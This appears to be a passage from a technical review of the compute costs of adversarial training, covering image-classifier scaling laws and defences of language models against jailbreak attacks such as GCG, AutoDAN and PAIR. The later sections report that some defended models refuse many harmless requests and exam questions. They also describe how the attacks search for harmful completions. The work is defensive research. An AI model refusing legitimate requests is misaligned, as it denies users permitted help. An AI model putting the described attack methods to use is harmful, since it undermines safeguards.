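The fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The remaining loss would be 0.48 with perfect synthetic images and is 0.56 with the best generator. Worse images raise the remaining loss and reduce the part of the loss that more data can remove, so a developer with a poor generator gains little by running it for longer.

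Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

The formula accurately predicted the loss on two datasets that the researchers had kept out of the fit. It was inaccurate for the lowest-quality images, so they also fitted a more complicated formula that covers all seven generators. The two formulas give nearly the same division of a budget between the network and the data. Both fits leave out small networks trained on large, high-quality datasets. These networks had a higher loss than predicted, but including them hardly changed the constants of the simpler formula.

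### Where the constant 7,822 comes from

To compare budgets, Bartoldson and colleagues needed the computation for each combination of N and D. They found that

FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D

was within 1% of the measured value for all their runs. The usual estimate for training a language model is 6ND, where D counts tokens, the short pieces of text that such a model processes. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the forward pass, which makes two operations, and the backward pass takes twice as many.

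The constant for CIFAR-10 is about 1,300 times larger. The attack search accounts for a factor of nine, and the remaining factor of about 145 arises because a convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image. A WideResNet has three stages, which work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions, and each stage has about four times as many weights as the one before. The average weight is therefore used at (1 × 1,024 + 4 × 256 + 16 × 64) / 21 ≈ 146 positions. This fits measurements by Debenedetti and colleagues, who found that a forward pass through a WideResNet with 36 million parameters takes 10.5 billion FLOPs, or about 290 per parameter. Multiplying 290 by the 27 forward passes in an adversarial training step gives roughly 7,800.

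Only the factor of nine is extra computation for robustness. Ordinary training of the same network also reuses each weight about 145 times, and an image contains much more than a token does.

### Dividing a larger budget

For a fixed number of FLOPs, a larger network leaves less computation for data. Minimising L under this constraint gives the best size for each:

N ∝ FLOPs^0.48 and D ∝ FLOPs^0.52

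The two exponents are almost equal because α and β are, so the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate. Poor data changes this balance. With data from their worst generator, Bartoldson and colleagues found exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the data, so most of any extra budget should go into the network. They found these exponents with a simpler method that takes the best run at each budget.

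Suppose the best use of a compute budget is a network with 80 million parameters trained on 340 million images. Training takes 7822 × 80 million × 340 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. If the budget rises a hundredfold, the network should grow by a factor of 100^0.48 ≈ 9.1, to 730 million parameters, and the dataset by a factor of 100^0.52 ≈ 11, to 3.7 billion images.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy against forty-step PGD is close to 1.26 − 0.75L, where L is the loss, and tends to be about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The table applies their constants to four budgets, with images from the best generator.

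| Training FLOPs | Parameters | Images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 8.8 million | 31 million | 62% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 80 million | 340 million | 71% |
| 2.1 × 10²² | 730 million | 3.7 billion | 76% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 billion | 41 billion | 79% |

Each row has a hundred times the budget of the row above, but the gain in accuracy falls from nine points to five and then to three. With images of this quality, no budget would take accuracy past about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues report a ceiling near 90%, but that assumes a perfect generator. Their more complicated formula gives a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers that ceiling to about 87%.

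### The record and the distance to human level

The scaling law showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it beat the record by about one point, reaching 71.59% under AutoAttack. The smaller network also takes less computation to run. Developers can shrink networks further, since one half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

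The researchers' best model has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different synthetic images, with some real CIFAR-10 images mixed in. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. By the formula above, the training run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Their method for estimating language-model training gives about 4 × 10²² FLOPs for Llama 7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. The classifier therefore took about a thirtieth as much computation as a general language model, although it only sorts tiny images into ten classes and misclassifies about a quarter of them under attack.

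This result was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. The second-place entry adds a filter to the same trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the filter reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. On CIFAR-100, the top entry dated from 2023 and had a robust accuracy of 42.67%. The rankings may be out of date, since RobustBench's code repository had gone eleven months without an update by February 2026.

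Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. It is also around 700 million times the computation of their best run, so the estimate is an extrapolation far beyond their data, and a small error in an exponent would change it by several powers of ten. Their shorter-range prediction, that a hundredfold increase in computation adds about five points, is much safer and already suggests that scaling up is a poor way to solve the problem. They conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and architectures.

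### Images that the attack really changes

If some loss remains no matter how large the network and dataset become, the formula may be wrong, or some test images may be impossible to classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the second possibility by examining the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions, marked each answer as low or high confidence, and later classified the originals. GPT-4 classified the altered versions as a fourth rater.

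The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If the people had also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost the same as the highest accuracy the formula predicts with perfect data.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters identified its original class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class because the attack had, for example, given a cat the features of a bird. In the rest, the object was too unclear to recognise. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

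Three raters are enough to show that an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change what an image depicts. When several people confidently see a bird in a picture labelled "cat", a classifier's mistake on that picture shouldn't count against it.

The study gives much weaker support for the exact share. The raters knew the dataset and belonged to the team whose formula predicted a ceiling, and no outside group checked their answers. They also made mistakes on the clean images. Their accuracy on the altered images was 25% lower, which puts their clean accuracy between 85% and 89%, so part of the human shortfall comes from small or unclear photographs and not from the attack. The error could also run the other way, because nobody tested the assumption that people would get all the remaining images right, and the attack targeted a network rather than people. The close match between 90.46% and the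 predicted ceiling may therefore be partly luck.

Invalid images may also affect training. The researchers show an image of a horse that looks much like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training, so training a network to label it a horse gives the network a bad example. They suggest removing such images from the training data too, but haven't measured how common they are.

### More computation without more data

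The earlier study by Debenedetti and colleagues measured how robust accuracy changes when computation grows but the amount of data hardly does. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps, using at most one million synthetic images. They then fitted a curve to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation, with accuracy proportional to FLOPs^0.01. On this curve, a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies accuracy by 100^0.01 ≈ 1.05, so a model at 57% would rise to about 60%.

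Models trained with synthetic data improved faster as computation grew than models trained without it. The researchers also trained a second model to predict each run's accuracy from its settings. The most useful inputs were whether the run used synthetic data, which loss it used and how many parameters the network had. The choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference in runs without synthetic data, but they mattered less when it was added, and network size mattered more. This fits the later scaling law, in which a larger network can't make up for a shortage of images.

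The two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author and Bartoldson commented on the earlier one. The curve fits the data only moderately well, with an R² of 0.76, and its runs cover just two orders of magnitude. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt a published training procedure from its description and code, but their version reached 59.92%, compared with 63.58% in the original paper. By their curve, a difference of that size corresponds to more than a hundredfold increase in computation. Details of the training procedure can therefore matter as much as the amount of computation, and it is hard to infer a trend from records that different groups set with different code.

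### AdvXL: small images and weak attacks first

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, an adversarial training method for much larger networks and datasets. The network first trains for a long stage on small images with a weak attack, then for a short stage on full-size images with a stronger one.

Most of the saving comes from the smaller images. AdvXL uses vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while one of 112 by 112 contains only 49. Each pass in the first stage therefore takes about a quarter of the computation, whether it is for an attack step or a weight update. The attack usually has one step in the first stage and three in the second.

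Wang, Li and colleagues tested these choices on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a network of about 87 million parameters, and measured accuracy against twenty-step PGD with a budget of 4/255:

- **Image size.** Shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the first stage reduced robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Keeping the full size but hiding three-quarters of the patches saved as much computation and gave 49.3% or 46.5%, depending on which patches were hidden.
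- **Attack steps in the first stage.** One, two and three steps gave 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%, although three steps took twice the computation of one.
- **Attack steps in the second stage.** Here the stronger attack helped. One step gave 50.6% and three gave 52.5%.
- **The second stage itself.** Without it, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. It took about 60% as much computation as the first stage, and spending the same amount on a longer first stage gave much worse results.

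A network can learn most of what it needs from adversarial examples that take little compute to generate, provided that stronger ones are added before training ends. Fast adversarial training uses a weak attack throughout, while AdvXL uses one only to prepare the network for stronger attacks.

Billions of labelled photographs do not exist, so Wang, Li and colleagues used captioned images from the web. A frozen text encoder from CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching picture, and the attack searches for changes to the picture that make the two lists less similar.

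The next table shows the growth in robust accuracy. All the networks also trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million images. ImageNet-21K has 13 million, LAION-400M has 400 million and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. Computation is relative to the first row.

| Network | Additional data | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
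| ViT-L | None | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M, longer training | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B, longer training | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1K alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H more than tripled the computation and added only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K, the same move added 2.2 points. Replacing ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-21K improved ViT-L by 1.4 points without longer training, so the gain came from the variety of the images. With about the same computation, ViT-L with LAION-400M did better than ViT-H with ImageNet-21K.

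The largest model, ViT-g, has about one billion parameters and processed 5.12 billion small images before its final training at higher resolution. Its accuracy was 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model, and 83.9% on clean images, compared with 78.9%. The larger scale also gave some protection against a kind of attack not used in training. ViT-g had trained only against per-pixel changes, but its accuracy against L2 attacks was 70.4%, about 14 points above the previous best for models trained this way.

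Training ViT-g took about 12 times as much computation as training the earlier model. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much. Nobody has run that version, so the accuracy lost by using less computation at this scale is unknown. In the small experiment, shrinking the images lowered accuracy by two points.

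### Why one study finds a ceiling and the other does not

Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign that accuracy had stopped improving, even in their longest runs, but the CIFAR-10 law includes an upper limit on accuracy. These findings are compatible for three reasons.

AdvXL was tested with a smaller perturbation budget, 4/255 instead of 8/255. A smaller change is less likely to make a cat look like a bird, so fewer test images should be impossible to classify. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks can also produce invalid images at higher resolutions, but nobody has counted them in the ImageNet test.

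The two projects also added different kinds of data. The CIFAR-10 generators were trained on the same collection of photographs, and their flaws account for the difference between the 84% and 90% ceilings. AdvXL added real photographs from the web, which include objects and scenes not found in ImageNet.

Saturation is also hard to detect when accuracy is still far below its limit. Accuracy rises by nine points between the first two rows of the CIFAR-10 table, and someone who had only those results could reasonably report no saturation. The AdvXL runs may be on a similar part of their own curve. Their robust accuracy can't exceed their clean accuracy, which was 83.9% for the largest model. Moving from ViT-H to ViT-g took 60% more computation and added 1.2 points under AutoAttack. This might be an early sign of slower progress, but two models are too few to tell.

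Fitting a curve with a floor to ImageNet results would take many runs at different sizes, and far more computation than it took for CIFAR-10. It is unclear whether the CIFAR-10 exponents apply to other networks or kinds of data. Language models need separate measurements, such as those in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which covers text classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters.

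### Large datasets without adversarial training

Ordinary training on more images also makes networks somewhat harder to fool, at least with attacks that don't use the network's gradients. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, mostly without adversarial examples. The tests included random noise, geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of familiar objects.

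On average, ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a network ten times as large with a rate 13.4 points lower. Larger networks had often been trained on larger datasets (correlation 0.59), so these simple comparisons can't fully separate the two effects. Data quality also mattered. DINOv2-G, trained on a carefully selected dataset, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Some SigLIP models did slightly worse despite training on about 155 times as many images.

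These attacks are much weaker than PGD in that they don't search for each network's weaknesses, but stronger in that they can change an image by any amount as long as a person can still recognise it. The results are weak evidence about accuracy under AutoAttack, but they show that a developer who cares about everyday corruptions may get more from a larger network and better data than from an attack search.

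Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on images covered with geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle patterns of a different shape, but not patterns in new colours.

### Spending computation when the model is used

A developer could also leave the training unchanged and use more computation on each input. Vision-language models, which take images and text, allow this because they can reason in words before they answer. Earlier work had found that longer reasoning helped OpenAI's models resist many text attacks. The benefit was small with altered images. The attack success rate on a vision version of OpenAI's o1 fell from 46% to 39% at the highest amount of reasoning shown.

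In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can use extra reasoning to follow an instruction such as "ignore the text in the image" only if it can still interpret the altered image well enough. In their account, adversarial training provides this ability, so models that are already robust should benefit most from extra reasoning.

Researchers tested three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model: one without adversarial training, one with light adversarial training of its image encoder, and one, Delta2, with large-scale adversarial training throughout. They repeated a defensive instruction in the prompt to give each model more to process, then counted how many PGD steps the attacker needed. With a very large budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average from 6.2 steps to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training and from 25.4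 to 63.2 for Delta2. The model with light adversarial training gained little at this budget, but at 16/255 its average rose from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

In another test, the models classified 200 pictures that an attacker had altered using other networks. They answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the ordinary model, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the difference between the models is less clear, because Delta2 gained just nine more correct answers than the ordinary model. Results from larger models without adversarial training fit better with the idea that reasoning helps adversarially trained models more. One with 90 billion parameters improved from 27.0% to 27.5%, and one with 72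 billion from 13.0% to 18.0%.

The step counts are the stronger evidence, although they come from only four images and three questions about each. They suggest that reasoning adds to adversarial training but doesn't replace it. Before any reasoning, the ordinary version of LLaVA was 24 points less accurate than Delta2 on the altered pictures, and reasoning recovered little of that difference. Reasoning also takes extra computation for every input, whereas a developer trains the model once. For a model that handles millions of images a day, that computation could soon exceed what the attack search took.

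Light adversarial training of the image encoder may be a reasonable compromise. McDonald and colleagues applied it to a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters and found that thousands of tokens of reasoning considerably improved the model's accuracy on altered pictures, but made little difference without that training.

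## Why attack search is expensive for language models, and cheaper substitutes

An attacker can raise or lower each pixel of an image by a tiny amount, so PGD can follow the gradient in small steps. An attacker changing a language model's prompt has to swap whole tokens. Searching over tokens can take more than a hundred times as many passes through the model as PGD, and most work on adversarial training for language models tries to avoid this search.

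### Why text is harder to search than pixels

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. The gradient of the loss shows which way to move an embedding, but almost no point in that direction is a token's embedding, so the attacker has to choose from the entries in the table.

Suppose embeddings have one coordinate and the attacker wants to make a harmful reply more likely by lowering its loss. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 3.0 and the gradient is −1. Two other tokens are at 0.5 and 2. The gradient predicts losses of 2.5 and 1.0, which favours the token at 2, but the loss curve bends and the true losses are 2.6 and 4.0. The attacker has to run the model on both tokens to find this out. On an image, PGD could move a short distance, compute a new gradient and stop before the curve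 turned upwards.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to add ten tokens to the end of a prompt, so trying them all is impossible. Even changing just one of the ten leaves 320,000 options, each of which would need its own forward pass.

### Counting the passes in a GCG search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps. Each iteration begins with a forward and a backward pass, which give a rough estimate of how every possible swap would change the loss. GCG then samples some of the most promising swaps, runs the model on each and keeps the best.

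Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted the passes for a version of GCG that tries 512 swaps per iteration. Each iteration takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, so five iterations take 2,570 passes, compared with 20 for ten steps of PGD. A full GCG attack on a finished model runs for many more iterations and can need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

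The candidate swaps within an iteration are independent, so many machines can test them at once. But the iterations must run in order, as PGD's steps do.

### R2D2: a stored pool of attacks

Running a full GCG attack for every training example at every step would take far too much compute. *HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024), which also provides a standard set of harmful requests for testing models, proposed a method called R2D2 to avoid this. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them gradually. At each training step, it runs five GCG iterations against the current model on each of eight attacks from the pool. It also refreshes 20% of the pool every 50 steps.

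Over the 500 steps of training, R2D2 works on each place in the pool about 22 times on average, for a total of about 111 GCG iterations. "Free" adversarial training saves work in a similar way by carrying a perturbation over from one batch to the next. In both methods, a saved attack can become outdated as the model changes. R2D2 makes about 22 weight updates before it returns to an attack, which may have stopped working by then.

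Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. GCG succeeded against the trained model in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The trained model also became more robust to every other attack tested, but sometimes only slightly. *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

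Even with a pool, the search takes most of the compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a version of R2D2 to train text classifiers, such as spam filters, built on three language models. By the paper's formulas, weight updates took only 0.6% of the FLOPs for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.9% for Qwen-2.5-3B and 2.5% for Pythia-1.4B.

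### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker move the embeddings directly, whether or not the new positions match any token. This makes the search continuous, so PGD works on it as it does on pixels. The perturbation budget ε, which limits how far each token's embedding can move, is a small fraction of the average embedding's size (0.05 for Mistral).

Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

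E[ log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y | x + δ) ] − E′[ log f(y′ | x′) ]

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. The first average is over harmful requests x, each with a harmful reply ŷ and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The attack search picks the δ within the budget that makes ŷ most likely. Training then makes ŷ less likely and y more likely at that perturbed input.

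The second average is over ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful. Without it, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. They also limited how much the first two terms could contribute, because when training pushed those terms too far, models stopped answering harmless requests.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because it compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, f₀:

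h = log[ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log[ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2. The model reaches it when, under attack, its odds of a refusal over the harmful reply are e² ≈ 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, which keeps the model close to the original.

### How much computation it saves

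Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for a complete R2D2 training run. CAPO takes 553,000, 299 times fewer, and CAT takes 234,000, about 700 times fewer. CAT needs fewer passes than CAPO because only one in eight of its examples requires an attack search. On the same kind of GPU, one weight update on Mistral took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the continuous methods, although R2D2's batch was four times as large.

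The figure for R2D2 assumes 2,000 training steps with 32 attack updates each, but *HarmBench* describes 500 steps with eight updates each. At the same batch size, *HarmBench*'s settings would take about 10.6 million passes, 19 times as many as CAPO and 45 times as many as CAT. It is unclear which settings produced the published model, so "299 times" is best treated as the upper end of a range. The ratio of 128.5 for a single attack update doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

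Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with one attack step instead of ten, which cuts the search from 20 passes to two. On Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model, one-step training reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for ten-step training. Scores on standard benchmarks were slightly worse. This is encouraging, but a result for one small model against one attack doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting.

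### Robustness and over-refusal

The next table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the target complies. The "harmless" column shows the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

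| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 60.3% |
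| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 56.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 61.7% |

R2D2 gives the best protection against GCG, the attack it trains on, but PAIR still succeeds 60% of the time (the paper's text gives 40%), and the model refuses more than half of the harmless requests. Its MMLU score doesn't reflect this problem because the standard version of the test leaves out the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation, and the model refuses much less without it. When Xhonneux and colleagues put the template back, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions. Zephyr trained with CAT, the continuous method, still refused 217.

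The harmless requests were phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story", because the harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands. The R2D2 model had partly learned to recognise this sentence pattern, so it tended to refuse requests phrased as commands and to accept the same requests, including harmful ones, when they began with "Could you please".

### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the attack deeper in the network. It runs the prompt through the first few layers, perturbs the hidden states (the lists of numbers these layers produce for each token), and passes the result through the remaining layers. PGD finds the perturbation as before. The backward pass can stop at the attacked layer, which saves a little computation.

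By He and colleagues' formula, a training step with eight attack steps at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B takes about as much computation as 22 forward passes. The search accounts for 15 of them, or about two-thirds. R2D2 needed the equivalent of about 490 forward passes for a training example of the same length. Since weight updates are no longer a negligible part of the total, it is worth reducing the computation for both the search and the updates, as He and colleagues' method tries to do.

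The whole network stays frozen, and the weight updates train only a small correction at one layer. The correction replaces the content of the hidden state along 64 directions with learned values and leaves the rest unchanged. It has between 0.0066% and 0.0203% as many parameters as the network.

The correction has to cover enough tokens. On Pythia, correcting only the last token left GCG with a success rate of 61%, while correcting the last 20 reduced it to 26%. This is because the last token collects information from earlier tokens through attention, so changes to those tokens reach the output even if the last hidden state is clean. Corrections close to the final layer also worked badly.

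One substitute runs PGD on a smaller copy of the network, called a surrogate, and applies the resulting perturbation to the full network. The surrogate omits a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two-thirds of the full network's parameters. Each neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and the neurons with the lowest scores are removed. On Pythia, removing the lowest-scoring quarter cut the computation per step by 20% but raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half the neurons raised it to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%. If the surrogate differs too much from the full network, the resulting perturbations are not harmful enough to train on.

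The table compares the methods at classifying film reviews. FLOPs are in trillions per 512-token training example.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, FLOPs | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG success | Pythia-1.4B, FLOPs | Pythia-1.4B, GCG success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | – | 97% | – | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 58% | 162 | 19% |
| CAT | 185 | 8% | 32 | 19% |
| LAT | 167 | 2% | 29 | 14% |
| Correction and surrogate | 140 | 15% | 20 | 33% |

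Compared with LAT, the combined method used 16% fewer FLOPs on Llama, 31% fewer on Pythia and 41% fewer on Qwen, an average of 29.6%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because part of the saving on Qwen comes from attacking a later layer than LAT did, which shortens the backward passes. The Llama figure may understate the saving, since it matches what the formula gives for a surrogate with no neurons removed.

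Measured running times fell by 32% on Pythia and 13% on Qwen. Peak memory on Qwen fell from 56 GB to 15 GB. The memory saving is the better reason to use the method, since it can allow training on a much smaller GPU. A developer who has enough memory for LAT would save less than a third of the computation by switching, and GCG attacks would succeed more than twice as often.

### WARDEN: more weight on hard examples

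CAT and CAPO average the loss over all the harmful requests in a batch. If the model already resists most of them, a few serious failures have little effect on the average. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose giving those failures more weight. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the attack search unchanged and replaces the average with the worst weighted average that stays close to equal weights. "Close" means a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most r. The resulting loss is

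min over λ ≥ 0 of λr + (λ + κ) · log( average of exp( Lᵢ / (λ + κ) ) )

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The gradient of this loss gives each example a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ)). Take four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, the hard example gets 29% of the weight, close to the 25% it would have in a plain average. If λ + κ is 1, it gets 71%. WARDEN can recalculate λ for every batch or adjust it slowly during training. Either way it works on a short list of losses and needs no further passes through the model, so the extra computation should be very small, although Zhang and colleagues publish no running times.

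They tested the method on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 40 HarmBench requests and four types of attack: plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. The method helped most where the original method had left many weaknesses. With λ recalculated for every batch, average attack success on Mistral trained with CAPO fell from 44% to 21%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. With a fixed λ, average attack success rose to 54%.

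Other models became more robust but also refused more harmless requests. On Zephyr with CAPO, attack success fell from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3 with CAT, the slowly adjusted version reduced attack success from 6.25% to zero and the share of harmless requests answered from 100% to 65%.

Some of the smaller improvements may come from differences between training runs. GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time against the CAT version of Llama 3 that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, but only 2.5% of the time against the publicly released CAT version. Against the version of WARDEN that kept answering every harmless request, it succeeded 17.5% of the time, which is better than their own CAT run but much worse than the released model. The tests also leave out PAIR, the attack that CAT defended against least well.

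WARDEN also works with MixAT, a method that combines embedding perturbations with attacks in real text. On Zephyr, GCG never succeeded against MixAT, but it succeeded 15% to 22.5% of the time against CAT. Including some real text in training may therefore help defend against some of the attacks that the continuous search misses. The advantage didn't hold on Llama 3, where GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time against MixAT.

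### Does the protection carry over to real prompts?

An attacker who uses a chatbot can only type text. Training on embeddings that match no text could in principle teach a model to resist inputs it will never receive, while leaving it vulnerable to text attacks.

The protection carries over to some extent to GCG and AutoDAN. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, which shows that the perturbations are responsible for the protection. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on about four models, all versions of Gemma.

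Fu and Wang (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a simplified transformer that is given a list of solved examples, each a pair of x and y, and must predict y for a new x. During training, the attacker shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to ε, while during testing it alters the last few examples themselves. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the test error that falls as the ε used in training rises.

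The embedding matrix, which converts inputs to embeddings, connects the two attacks. Its singular values measure how much it stretches or shrinks different directions. If it stretches one direction fivefold, an input change of 0.1 in that direction moves the embedding by 0.5, which exceeds a training budget of 0.2. The proof implies that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT on the variance of the singular values, and report a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness on six language models and six attacks.

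The theory led to an improvement on real models, which counts in its favour. But it assumes a linear transformer whose inputs are lists of real numbers that an attacker can change by any small amount. It explains why robustness can pass through an embedding matrix, but does not establish how well a small region around each embedding covers the jumps from one token to another.

The protection fails most clearly against large changes to the prompt. PAIR rewrites the whole request, and CAT reduced its success rate on Mistral only from 90% to 77.5% and did not reduce it on Phi-3-mini. CAPO stopped every PAIR attack on Phi-3-mini, so the choice of loss matters as well as the kind of perturbation. Polite rewording, with no search, still worked on 15% of harmful requests to Mistral trained with CAT. On Gemma, it worked on 5% before CAPO training and 10% after.

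LAT also does poorly on a task that He and colleagues call PasswordMatch, in which a classifier checks a password. The inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so an attacker who adds ten tokens changes a large part of the text. GCG succeeded 92% of the time without a defence and 88% after LAT. The correction-and-surrogate method reduced this to 52%, and R2D2, which trains on real token attacks, reduced it to 4%. On longer texts, LAT was more robust than R2D2 at classifying film reviews but less robust at detecting spam, where attacks succeeded 29% of the time against LAT and 11% against R2D2. LAT's search uses less compute, but it is therefore a poor replacement for token attacks when the attacker controls much of the input.

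The attacks in these tests were also limited. The evaluation by He and colleagues ran GCG for only ten iterations, fewer than the 11 or more used to train their R2D2 baseline. A longer search would probably find more failures. Xhonneux and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each used 40 requests because GCG takes so much compute, so each success changes the measured success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Zero successes out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

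Xhonneux and colleagues included an attack designed to adapt to its target, and its success rate on Phi-3-mini fell from 100% to zero after either kind of training. When they removed the budget from the embedding attack, it defeated every model they had trained. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can carry out that attack, though a user who can only type text can't.

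## How the cost changes with language-model size and with each new attack

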